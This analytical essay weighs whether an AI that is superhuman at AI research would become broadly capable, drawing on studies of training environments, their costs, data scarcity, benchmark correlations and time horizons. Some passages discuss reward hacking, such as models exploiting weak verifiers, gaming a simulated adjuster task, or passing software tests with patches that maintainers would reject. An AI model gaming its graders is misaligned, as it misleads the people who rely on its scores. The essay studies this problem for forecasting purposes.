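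These results suggest that the insurance environment should require the model to actually change the claims record, search an untidy file and weigh conflicting evidence over many steps, and should include policies from dozens of insurers. They don't show that such practice would help with nursing or diplomacy. Xie and colleagues knew which tasks they wanted to improve and chose exercises with the same components. A set of environments for general skills would need components that nearly every field shares, and those may make up less of the work when the fields are very different.

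### More problems or more kinds of problem

A program can generate unlimited sorting problems, but they may teach a model only sorting. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the number of problems from their variety. It uses 400 hand-built environments, including sorting, Sudoku, integration and path-finding. Each can produce unlimited problems, and moves on to harder ones once the model gets 90% right at the current highest difficulty level.

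Zeng and colleagues trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the environments and tested them on 50 others. Adding environments improved all four models' performance on the unseen ones. In another experiment, they started with a model that had stopped improving on its original collection of 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing power.

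*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result with programming. In its experiments, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved more on maths after practising 20,000 invented problems of four kinds than after practising 25,000 real contest problems. The invented problems differed from the real ones in other ways besides variety, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

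It is harder to say whether the gains level off. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped more with unseen tool-use tasks than going from 75 to 85. The paper presents this as diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a constant gain per environment would produce the same pattern.

*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, gives better evidence of a slowdown. The researchers created 1,978 environments. As they increased the number used in training, the average score on selected parts of three tool-use benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after the first 500 environments.

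A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), concludes that performance rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of environments, but that the gains soon run out if the environments are too similar. The logarithmic pattern is

score(*n*) = score(1) + *g* × log₂(*n*)

where *n* is the number of environments and *g* is the gain from each doubling. If *g* is two points, going from 256 environments to 512 adds two points, and gaining two more takes another 512. Progress continues, but the 1,000th environment adds only about a tenth as much as the 100th.

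Adding environments with new rules probably helps more than adding tasks under the existing rules. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that extra tasks in a fixed environment mainly make a model better within that environment's rules, while environments with different rules teach it to adapt. By that argument, training on 10,000 more water-damage claims would improve general ability less than training on a few hundred varied tasks in tax, logistics and hospital administration.

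The experiments support only a limited version of that argument. Zeng and colleagues tested their model on unseen environments from the same hand-built collection as its training environments. *EnvFactory* and *Agent-World* mostly measured the use of software tools. None of these results shows that training in a thousand varied environments would improve a model's judgement about a leaking pipe.

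### What environments cost

Prices from around the start of 2026 vary widely. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times the ordinary price.

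Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. If developers reuse the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize uses this estimate to argue that AI companies should buy expensive, high-quality tasks, which are what it sells. But the basic point is sound, since training on a bad task wastes as much computing power as training on a good one uses.

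AI companies already buy environments in large numbers. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks to train V3.2. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. For comparison, they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing at about $19 billion.

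These figures allow a rough estimate of what it would take to build training environments for every field. Suppose there are 1,000 fields and each needs 1,000 tasks. At $2,000 each, a million tasks would cost $2 billion, and training on them would cost another $2.4 billion at Mechanize's rate. A leading AI company could afford that. But if each task took one engineer a week, the million tasks would take about 20,000 years of work, and hiring enough good engineers would be much harder than finding the money.

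A thousand tasks per field might also be far too few. In the Surge experiments, training on collections of 363 and 1,700 tasks improved the models, but they still failed many of the tests. Nobody knows how many tasks it takes to make a model superhuman at handling claims. Barber and Denain's interviewees already struggle to maintain quality as they grow, partly because managers must check that contractors aren't getting a language model to do the work.

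### A week of work for each failure

Some critics see all this labour as a sign that AI abilities are narrow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes Mechanize's work as one engineer spending a week to patch one observed failure in a frontier model. He doubts that companies can reach superintelligence this way, and sees no good reason why automating AI research should end the need for such patches. He concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this description suggests, but would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

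Mechanize says that one engineer handles each task, typically in about a week, and that most of the effort goes into refining the grader. But it wants each task to be difficult in several ways, so "one failure" understates what a task can cover. The week is also the time needed to build a reliable test, which is weak evidence of how much a model learns from it. The office experiment by Ritchie and colleagues is some evidence that a small collection of tasks can improve a model at quite different kinds of work.

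Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host (not Dylan Patel, Kourabi's co-author), draws a broader conclusion in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them in advance to use Excel or a web browser, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. He adds that a company doesn't need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides to automate AI research. Companies do so anyway, which suggests to him that they expect models to keep generalising poorly.

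The PowerPoint argument is fairly weak, because AI companies also need to sell products now. A company could expect much better learning in two years and still train its current model to make slides. Patel considers a better objection, that it is more efficient to teach a model a common skill once than to have each copy learn it on the job. He accepts this for browsers and terminals, but thinks people who make this objection underestimate how many skills are specific to one workplace.

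Patel's example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that the task depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that her job contains many more such tasks, which change from day to day, so nobody will build an environment for each one. This is a strong objection to relying on purpose-built environments for every job. It is weaker against a system that learns the general skill from many laboratories and then needs only a few examples from a new one.

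The amount companies spend on training environments shows that today's models don't generalise well enough to satisfy customers without targeted practice. That counts against relying on carry-over alone to close the generality gap, but targeted practice could still close it if somebody could build enough environments.

### Having AI build the environments

One routine kind of AI research is finding something a model does badly, building a training environment for it, training the model and checking the result. This work applies known methods and needs no new theory of learning. An AI that could do it reliably could work on hundreds of fields in parallel, so broad ability might come from many narrow additions. The AI wouldn't have to be a superhuman researcher, because this work takes less research taste than finding a better learning algorithm.

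This also answers one of Patel's objections. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. Building environments doesn't require that discovery, because abundant AI labour would make up for inefficient learning.

*Agent-World* is a small working version of this idea. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, searched the web for data on topics like those in product documents, organised it into databases, and wrote tools for using them, along with tasks, solutions and verifiers. After each round of training, it examined the trained model's failures and wrote guidelines for new tasks targeting them. That last step is much like what Mechanize pays engineers to do.

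The model that built the training environments didn't have to be good at the work itself. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.7% on MCP-Mark, a hard benchmark of tool use, while an 8-billion-parameter model trained in its environments scored 8.9%. But the smaller model had first imitated 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model, so the environments may not be the only reason for its higher score. Both scores are also far below the 53.1% that the paper reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

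Zeng and colleagues had less success using frontier models to build environments for *RLVE*. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generating valid and varied problems, and making verifiers that could handle every form of answer. The team decided it was worth building all 400 environments by hand. Models have become much better at programming since the paper appeared in November 2025, so its finding may already be out of date for puzzles, where a program can determine the correct answer.

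Judgement is harder to automate. *Agent-World* keeps a task only if an AI agent succeeds at it in at least two of five attempts. This removes impossible tasks, but it can't reliably remove tasks where the builder and the agent make the same mistake. Suppose the official answer to an insurance claim treats a slow leak as a burst pipe, and the agent makes the same mistake half the time. There is then an 81% chance that at least two of its five attempts will match the wrong answer, so *Agent-World* will probably keep the task and training will reward the mistake.

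There is little direct evidence on how often models exploit verifiers written by other AIs, but automatic graders for software have a discouraging record. According to Reed, the human maintainers of the programs in SWE-Bench would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Verifiers could easily be worse in fields that their builder understands less well. However, Barber and Denain note that models have become less prone to reward hacking over the past year, and an AI that builds verifiers could run thousands of attempts to look for loopholes before training starts.

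Some loopholes are visible only to someone who knows the field. Anyone can see that quoting every clause in a policy is a trick, but only an experienced adjuster may notice if the model starts classifying doubtful leaks as "sudden" because the simulated customers then complain less. An AI that builds training environments doesn't have to start as an expert, because writing and checking a problem can take less knowledge than solving it, and each round of training may prepare the AI to write harder problems. But it does need a reliable way to tell whether each round taught the right thing.

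Zeng and colleagues' integration environment suggests a way around part of this problem. It starts with a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the verifier has the answer without solving anything. An insurance environment could likewise start with a hidden fact, such as a pipe that has dripped for four months, and then generate the stains, plumber's report and emails that such a leak would leave. The verifier would already have the true cause, so it could reward a model for judging better than any human adjuster. The remaining difficulty is making the evidence realistic, because if every simulated slow leak leaves a tidy brown ring, the model will learn to look for that ring.

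How quickly a superhuman AI researcher could do all this depends on how much labour it supplies. Under the April 2025 definition, it supplies the equivalent of 900,000 top researchers, who would finish a million tasks in little more than a week if each did one a week. Under the December definition, it supplies the equivalent of 1,000, who would need about 20 years at the same rate. That labour uses only 1% of the company's computing power, though, so the company could finish sooner by running more copies.

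Neither figure is a forecast. Refining a grader involves waiting for long attempts to finish, and the same computing power has to train the models and run other research. People may also have to check the results. If each of the million tasks needed ten hours of an expert's time, 10,000 experts working full time would take about six months. In fields that keep records of real cases, an AI could reduce that time by checking its simulations against those records.

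## Finding the fields where practice data does not exist

If Lifland's second argument for transfer is right, most purpose-built environments would be unnecessary. An AI with superhuman data efficiency could start work after reading a few dozen real insurance claims and the adjusters' notes, instead of practising on a thousand simulated claims. But those real claims have to exist somewhere the AI can read them, and someone has to know which decisions were right.

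Lifland left this condition largely outside the forecast. In the thread under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he said data collection "feels like it should be treated separately" from the research activities that speed up in the forecast. Tom Reed thinks data collection will determine how fast AI becomes broadly capable.

### Reed's case against learning in a data centre

Reed assumes that becoming skilled at a task requires practising that task. He notes that models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but consistently lost at tic-tac-toe, and he attributes such unevenness mainly to what the models had a chance to practise. The office-work experiment is evidence against a strict version of this assumption, because Qwen improved at repairing software. But that improvement was modest, and the forecast requires superhuman skill.

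Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack practice data for most work. The internet is full of source code, which is what programmers actually produce, but for most other jobs it has descriptions, commentary and advice instead. A negotiator's memoir leaves out most of what she said and nearly everything she considered saying. Reed notes that there is "no Github" for closing a round of start-up investment. He also finds that Claude writes convincingly about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good over strategies that win. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting models to code as well as they do today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most fields are in that position now.

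Better data efficiency can't help, he argues, where there is no relevant data. The condition for learning a field from its records is roughly

records available × efficiency gain ≥ records needed at today's efficiency

Suppose a model today would need 300,000 scored negotiations to learn to negotiate, and a company has 300. If the model became ten times more efficient at learning from data, it would still need 30,000, so it would take a thousandfold gain to make the company's 300 enough. If the company has no records, the model can't learn from them however efficient it becomes.

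The arithmetic is right, but few fields have no data. Courts publish disputed contracts, and business schools run negotiation exercises. A much better learner could learn enough from a small archive that is useless to today's models, so the argument from zero is weaker for fields with a little data than for fields with none.

Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing practice data, because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and because some of the data depends on preferences that people haven't yet revealed. He concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only after companies deploy it there and persuade their customers to share the results. He allows that an AI company could instead build its own factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors, though this would be expensive. He also thinks AI companies might take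 over whole industries one at a time to get the data.

### When a test score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a company tries many training methods for negotiation and keeps the one with the best score in a simulation. Each score combines the method's real effect with an error, because the simulated supplier isn't quite like a real one. The winner will usually be a good method that also got a lucky error. If the effects and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then on average

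real gain = measured gain × V(effect) ÷ [V(effect) + V(error)]

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If the two variances are equal, half of the measured gain is real. If the error has nine times the variance of the effect, only a tenth is real.

Errors of this kind slow progress without stopping it. Reed expects something worse, a "Goodhart Singularity", in which an AI's test scores improve but it only appears to approach superintelligence. That requires errors that the AI can learn to exploit in training, such as a simulated supplier who always gives in to threats.

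Reed's main evidence is his figure for SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading but that maintainers would reject. It matches METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), although he writes of "AI auto-graders" and the grader in that study runs ordinary software tests. (Reed repeated the description in a recording made in August 2026.)

METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences in taste or standards. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that they would accept roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some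 of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were just badly written.

Reed also writes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the rate at which maintainers accept the work. METR's results don't support that, because acceptance rose as well. Acceptance seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

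Each model in the study had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from real projects can also reject good work, because programmers wrote them to check one specific change. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked.

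The software evidence therefore suggests discounting test scores heavily, but not dismissing the improvement altogether. Scores in other fields could well need a bigger discount, since few fields have tests as good as software's. Software developers can also improve their tests with records of which patches maintainers accepted. A company training a model to negotiate would have much less to check its simulation against.

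### Preferences that people have not yet revealed

Even a flawless simulator of known facts would lack some of the data, Reed argues, because the data doesn't exist until people act. He calls this a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. Prices bring some of it together as people buy and sell, so a central planner can't collect it in advance. (Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.)

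For example, a café owner may wonder whether her neighbours would pay £9 for a new sandwich. Neither she nor an AI in a data centre, however intelligent, can look up the answer, because most of the neighbours have never thought about it and will decide when they see the sandwich.

But the best restaurant consultant also has to guess, and an ASI has to be much better than the best human, not omniscient. It might guess better than the consultant by studying sales of similar sandwiches in ten thousand other towns. The consultant's advantage is that she has spent years watching customers and has seen many things that no till records. So the Hayekian point limits how well anyone can predict people, but it puts AI at a disadvantage only where humans have learned from experience that nobody wrote down. An AI may also have little room to be far better than the best person in fields where luck decides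 most outcomes.

### Why AlphaZero needed no records

Reed compares training a language model for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games of chess. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned only from games it played against itself. It started with the rules and an untrained neural network. For any position, the network estimated who would win and which moves were promising. A search procedure used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had suggested. After each game, training adjusted the network's estimates to better match the moves the search had rated highest and the game's result. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

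Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, puts the total at 40 million games. No human has time to play that many, but a computer could generate them easily because the rules determine exactly the position after each move and the score at the end.

The rules also determine what the opponent wants. Anything that helps one chess player hurts the other, so a program that learns to play itself and becomes very hard to beat should also be hard for a stranger to beat. But in a negotiation both sides can gain from a good deal, and two copies of one model might develop ways of reaching deals with each other that would baffle a human supplier.

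AlphaZero learned without any human games, so a field can have no records and still offer unlimited practice. Reed's premise about zero data is therefore decisive only where his premise about simulation also holds. AI may need records to start learning harder games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 recorded human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* asks whether even AlphaStar could respond well to a tactic that appeared in neither the human games nor its games against itself.

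AlphaZero's method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. A superhuman AI researcher might similarly invent a learning method that works in hundreds of fields, but still need to practise each field before becoming skilled in it. Its breadth would then come from better learning methods, without the carry-over in Lifland's first argument.

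In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI by how fast it learns new tasks instead of how many it can already do. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, partly because a mathematical theorem shows that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. But that theorem covers every possible problem, including an endless number with no pattern to learn. Accounting and medicine have much in common by comparison, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt that one system could learn both. Learning speed is still the right measure for Lifland's second argument.

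### How much less data a model could need

People learn language from far less text than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens sees 50,000 to 500,000 times as many as a person does.

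Larger models need less data to reach the same level, but Patel argues that size alone can't close the gap. In experiments, a language model's prediction error roughly follows

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. When a company divides its computing power well between model size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the *N* term, so the *D* term could double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.3, the model would need about a tenth of the data, since 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10. That is a small reduction beside a gap of at least 50,000 times.

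*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are mostly unfair, because they set an experienced person against a network that starts from nothing. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game. With ordinary graphics, players finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects, players needed more than 20 minutes, and many resorted to memorising moves. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore prior knowledge. A pretrained model has prior knowledge too, and can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

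Patel replies that models remain inefficient learners even after pretraining. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Patel has the stronger argument about current models, but Lifland's argument is about a learning method that automated researchers would invent, so present spending can't refute it.

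Recent experiments have reduced the data that models need, usually by using more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gets more from limited text by combining separately trained models and by penalising large parameter values, which discourages memorisation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Q Labs achieved this tenfold gain within a few weeks. Closing the whole gap would take five or six successive tenfold gains, and techniques that work on 100 million tokens may help less on trillions.

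Some of the most striking gains come from systems that learn to predict an environment and then practise in the simulation they have learned. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4 (2025), which learned to simulate the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then learned to obtain diamonds, which takes a long chain of steps, by practising in that simulation and never playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 (2024) scored above the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play, though it struggled in some games with rare rewards.

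These results support Lifland's view that a better method can replace a lot of experience. But both systems learned computer games, which have fixed rules and clear rewards. According to the same essay, nobody has yet shown a learned simulation that is general enough to train a language model in everything it does. A simulation learned from records also cannot be better than those records. If no customer in the records has dealt with an AI salesman, the simulated customers will react to it as if it were human.

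Poor data efficiency may not matter much for common tasks, since a company pays for the training once and, as Patel points out, uses the result in billions of sessions. But for the forecast to be right, AI must also surpass humans at rare tasks, where a company can't collect a million examples no matter how much it spends.

### Learning after release

A new employee learns her employer's customers and habits on the job. An AI that could do this as well as she does would need much less practice data before it started. Researchers call this ability to keep learning after training "continual learning".

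Current models learn within a session but lose most of what they learned when it ends. Dwarkesh Patel describes drafting an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad until he rewrote several paragraphs himself. Its suggestions then became good, but the next session started from nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks Patel could fix much of this by putting more work into his tools. That seems plausible for a writer's style, since he can put many of his preferences into a file that the model reads each time. Written notes are less useful for skills that nobody can put into words, such as telling a macrophage from a cell that only looks like one.

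Reed doubts that automated researchers in an isolated data centre could develop good continual learning, because they couldn't compare learning methods without a varied set of real problems. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, since archived records could supply those problems. The researchers could train a model on data that excludes tax law, then measure how quickly it learned tax law from archived cases with each method. They could repeat the test with radiology, accounting and other fields that have good records. They couldn't be sure the best method would also work in fields without records, but a method that had helped models quickly learn forty unfamiliar fields would have a good chance of working in the next one.

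Greenblatt thinks the first superhuman AI researcher would probably learn about as efficiently as people do, at least when its other advantages are included. If he is right, it could learn most jobs from the kind of experience a human trainee gets. But it would still need access to that experience, which trainees get by working with clients and colleagues.

AI companies' customers already use models for office work, and a commenter under Reed's essay expects the industries that are easiest to enter to supply the data for further progress. Companies could collect much of this data before anyone automates AI research. A superhuman AI researcher might then start with years of office records and have to wait only for data from fields where earlier models had been too weak to be useful.

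Driving shows how much data deployment can produce and how much current methods can need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own and that Tesla's have driven about 10 billion under their drivers' supervision. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. The essay attributes the gap partly to the small computers in cars, since Tesla's has only 16 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes replies that if any existing algorithm could spend 18 simulated years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have used it by now, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

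Running many copies of an AI can't solve every data problem. A million copies could handle ten million cases a day at ten cases each, but in many fields only the customer learns how a case turned out, and she may not want to share it. Adding copies also doesn't shorten the wait when a result takes two years.

### Four questions to ask about a field

A forecaster can sort fields by how an AI could get practice in them, using four questions:

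- Do records of the work exist, including the steps and the results, and can an AI company get them? If so, a data-efficient learner can start with the archive.
- Can anyone score an attempt reliably? If a program can do it, an AI may be able to generate its own practice, as AlphaZero did, without any records.
- How long does a result take? Archives contain results that have already arrived, but nobody can learn from a new method's results until they come in.
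- Does success depend on how other people respond? If so, a simulation has to predict those people, who may behave differently once AI is involved.

The answers often differ between tasks within one job, so it helps to split a job into its tasks before answering. The table applies the questions to four fields.

| Field | Records | Scoring | Time to a result | Other people's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
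| Theorem proving | Many finished proofs, few failed attempts | Exact, for formal proofs | Usually seconds or minutes | Hardly matter |
| Drug development | Extensive, but companies keep much of it private | Good in large trials, weaker in the laboratory | Days in the laboratory, years in patients | Matter in trials and approval |
| Company management | Extensive, but mostly confidential | Profits are clear, but their causes often aren't | Days for some prices, years for a strategy | Matter a great deal |
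| Political campaigning | Many polls and adverts, few private discussions | Exact vote count, but only one per race | Days for a poll, often years for an election | Decide the outcome |

Theorem proving is the closest of the four to chess. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, so the model can practise on millions of statements without human help. The check doesn't cover whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. It also doesn't cover whether a theorem is worth proving, which depends partly on what other mathematicians find useful. An AI could therefore become superhuman at proving theorems well before it was superhuman at every part of a mathematician's job.

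Drug development mixes quick and slow tasks. Chemists can often test within days whether a compound attaches to a protein, and companies have archives of compounds that failed. A data-efficient AI could learn a lot from both. But an AI rewarded for finding compounds that attach to the protein would favour them whether or not they help patients, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Only a clinical trial can settle whether a drug works, and trials often take years.

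A good simulation could replace some experiments if the AI notices where the simulation is wrong. Clark describes a test of this skill in materials science. An agent receives an unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it, and the results of one experiment. It may design four more experiments, and must then report the material's properties and its uncertainty about them. In some versions, the simulator's physics is wrong and nobody tells the agent. Drug researchers face the same problem with the human body, which is far more complicated. An AI could become much better than people at choosing experiments and still have to wait for clinical trials.

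Companies keep plenty of records of how they are managed, in emails, budgets and minutes, but rarely let outsiders see them. Managers' decisions are also hard to score, because profits may rise after a good strategy, a rival's mistake or a fall in interest rates, and nobody can rerun the year with a different manager. Some parts of the job, such as setting prices on a website, give quick results. To learn the rest, an AI would probably need to be deployed in firms, as Reed argues. Once thousands of firms used it, it could compare decisions across more firms than any human manager has experienced.

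Political campaigning depends most on other people. Reed says that a model could predict every word of a Robert Caro biography without being able to become president. Campaigns can test adverts and slogans within days, so an AI could learn that part of the work quickly. Learning how to win the election is harder, because thousands of decisions produce a single result and the opponent changes tactics along the way. Voters may also stop responding to an appeal once every campaign uses it, which would make old records misleading. But human strategists have the same trouble, since even a veteran may have worked on only thirty races and won some of them by luck. An AI could surpass her at everything a campaign can test in a week, years before anyone could tell whether it was better at the rest.

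## Measuring how far other fields trail AI research today

If Reed is right that skill comes mainly from practice, models should be weakest in fields where practice data is scarce. Test results now cover enough models and professions for researchers to measure how uneven AI abilities are. They can check whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and they can measure the lag between models reaching some level in software and reaching it elsewhere. Both methods measure models that companies trained to be good at many things, and a system trained mainly for AI research might have more uneven abilities.

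### One number for many tests

Suppose a researcher has a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. She rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Its share of the total variance measures how well a single number per model can summarise the whole table. (Factor analysis, a related method, considers only the variance that the benchmarks have in common.)

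If every pair of *K* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the share would be

share = [1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*] ÷ *K*

With 12 benchmarks, the first component accounts for 8% of the variance if the correlation between every pair is zero, and 81% if it is 0.79. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the fact that the scores correlate and doesn't explain why they do.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave similar positive weights to science questions, programming, maths contests and games. In a separate analysis, Epoch found that the median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, and that the correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks of different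 kinds (0.68) as between those of the same kind (0.79).

Analyses from 2026 used fewer benchmarks and found that a single factor explained more of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 copy of a public leaderboard and found that the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across 12 benchmarks. Zhu's sample consists of 96 model configurations, so a model with several effort settings counts more than once.

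Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. They didn't form a separate group under the rule Zhu fixed in advance. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and using three factors instead of the average raised that to 81%. So a current model's general ability predicts fairly well how it will do on tests of professional work.

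Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in human cognitive tests, compared with 90% for 19 AI models on five benchmarks. But he also explains why the AI figure is inflated. Companies design each model to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Companies also train their models on overlapping text and work to raise their scores on the same well-known tests.

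Krakauer found tentative evidence that models' scores on different benchmarks are becoming less correlated. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contains four models, so he treats the fall as provisional. He also found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, though that figure may rest on as few as five models.

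### How companies could produce this pattern without transfer

A company could train its models separately on two unrelated skills, such as translating poetry and predicting protein shapes, and spend more on both each year. If the models' scores on each skill rose from 20% to 40% to 60%, the scores would correlate perfectly without any transfer between the skills, because dropping the poetry training would have left the protein scores unchanged.

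Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, every ability needs its own work, and models improve at everything because customers want that and developers pay for the work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the generality gap would be tiny in the deep one. In the contingent one, becoming superhuman at AI research would do almost nothing to make a model better at law or medicine.

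Comparing models of the same age removes one cause of the correlation. Zhu subtracted the part of every score that release date predicts and repeated the factor analysis. This in effect measures whether a model that beats its contemporaries on one test also beats them on others. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

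Even 59.6% isn't evidence of transfer, because models released in the same month still differ in size and training budget, and an increase in either can raise every score at once. The adjustment may also remove some real transfer, since later models may be better at law partly because they are better at coding.

The small second component in Epoch's data is more useful here, because it reflects a company's choice to specialise. High-scoring models were good at long tasks with tools but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

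A company hurrying to automate AI research would probably specialise in a similar way, so this is the closest the benchmark data comes to the system in the forecast. The evidence is still thin, because the second component was only borderline significant and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

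Human test scores correlate too, and chess masters are on average more intelligent than other people, but teaching someone chess seems to do little for their other skills. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many studies of training in chess, music and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The benefits for distant skills were smallest in the best-designed studies, such as those that gave the comparison group another activity, and Sala and Gobet concluded that training rarely improves distant skills. These results show that people's test scores can correlate strongly even when training one skill does almost nothing for others. Neural networks may differ from people in this respect, and the controlled experiments on models did find some transfer.

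Correlations support another reason to expect an AI that automates AI research to be skilled in other fields. The first superhuman AI researcher will probably come from a company that also sells models for office work, law and medicine. If the company builds them all on the same base model, the AI researcher will inherit whatever skill the company has already paid to develop in those fields. How much it inherits depends on how far those fields trail AI research at the time.

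### Calculating a lag with dates

To calculate a lag, a forecaster needs a level of ability that means the same thing in both fields. METR uses the time that a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is roughly

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*))]

where *h* is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software tests give an average β of about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at about 23% of four-hour tasks.

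METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. Graduate-level science questions, maths contests and software tasks had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or through web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was doubling only about every 20 months.

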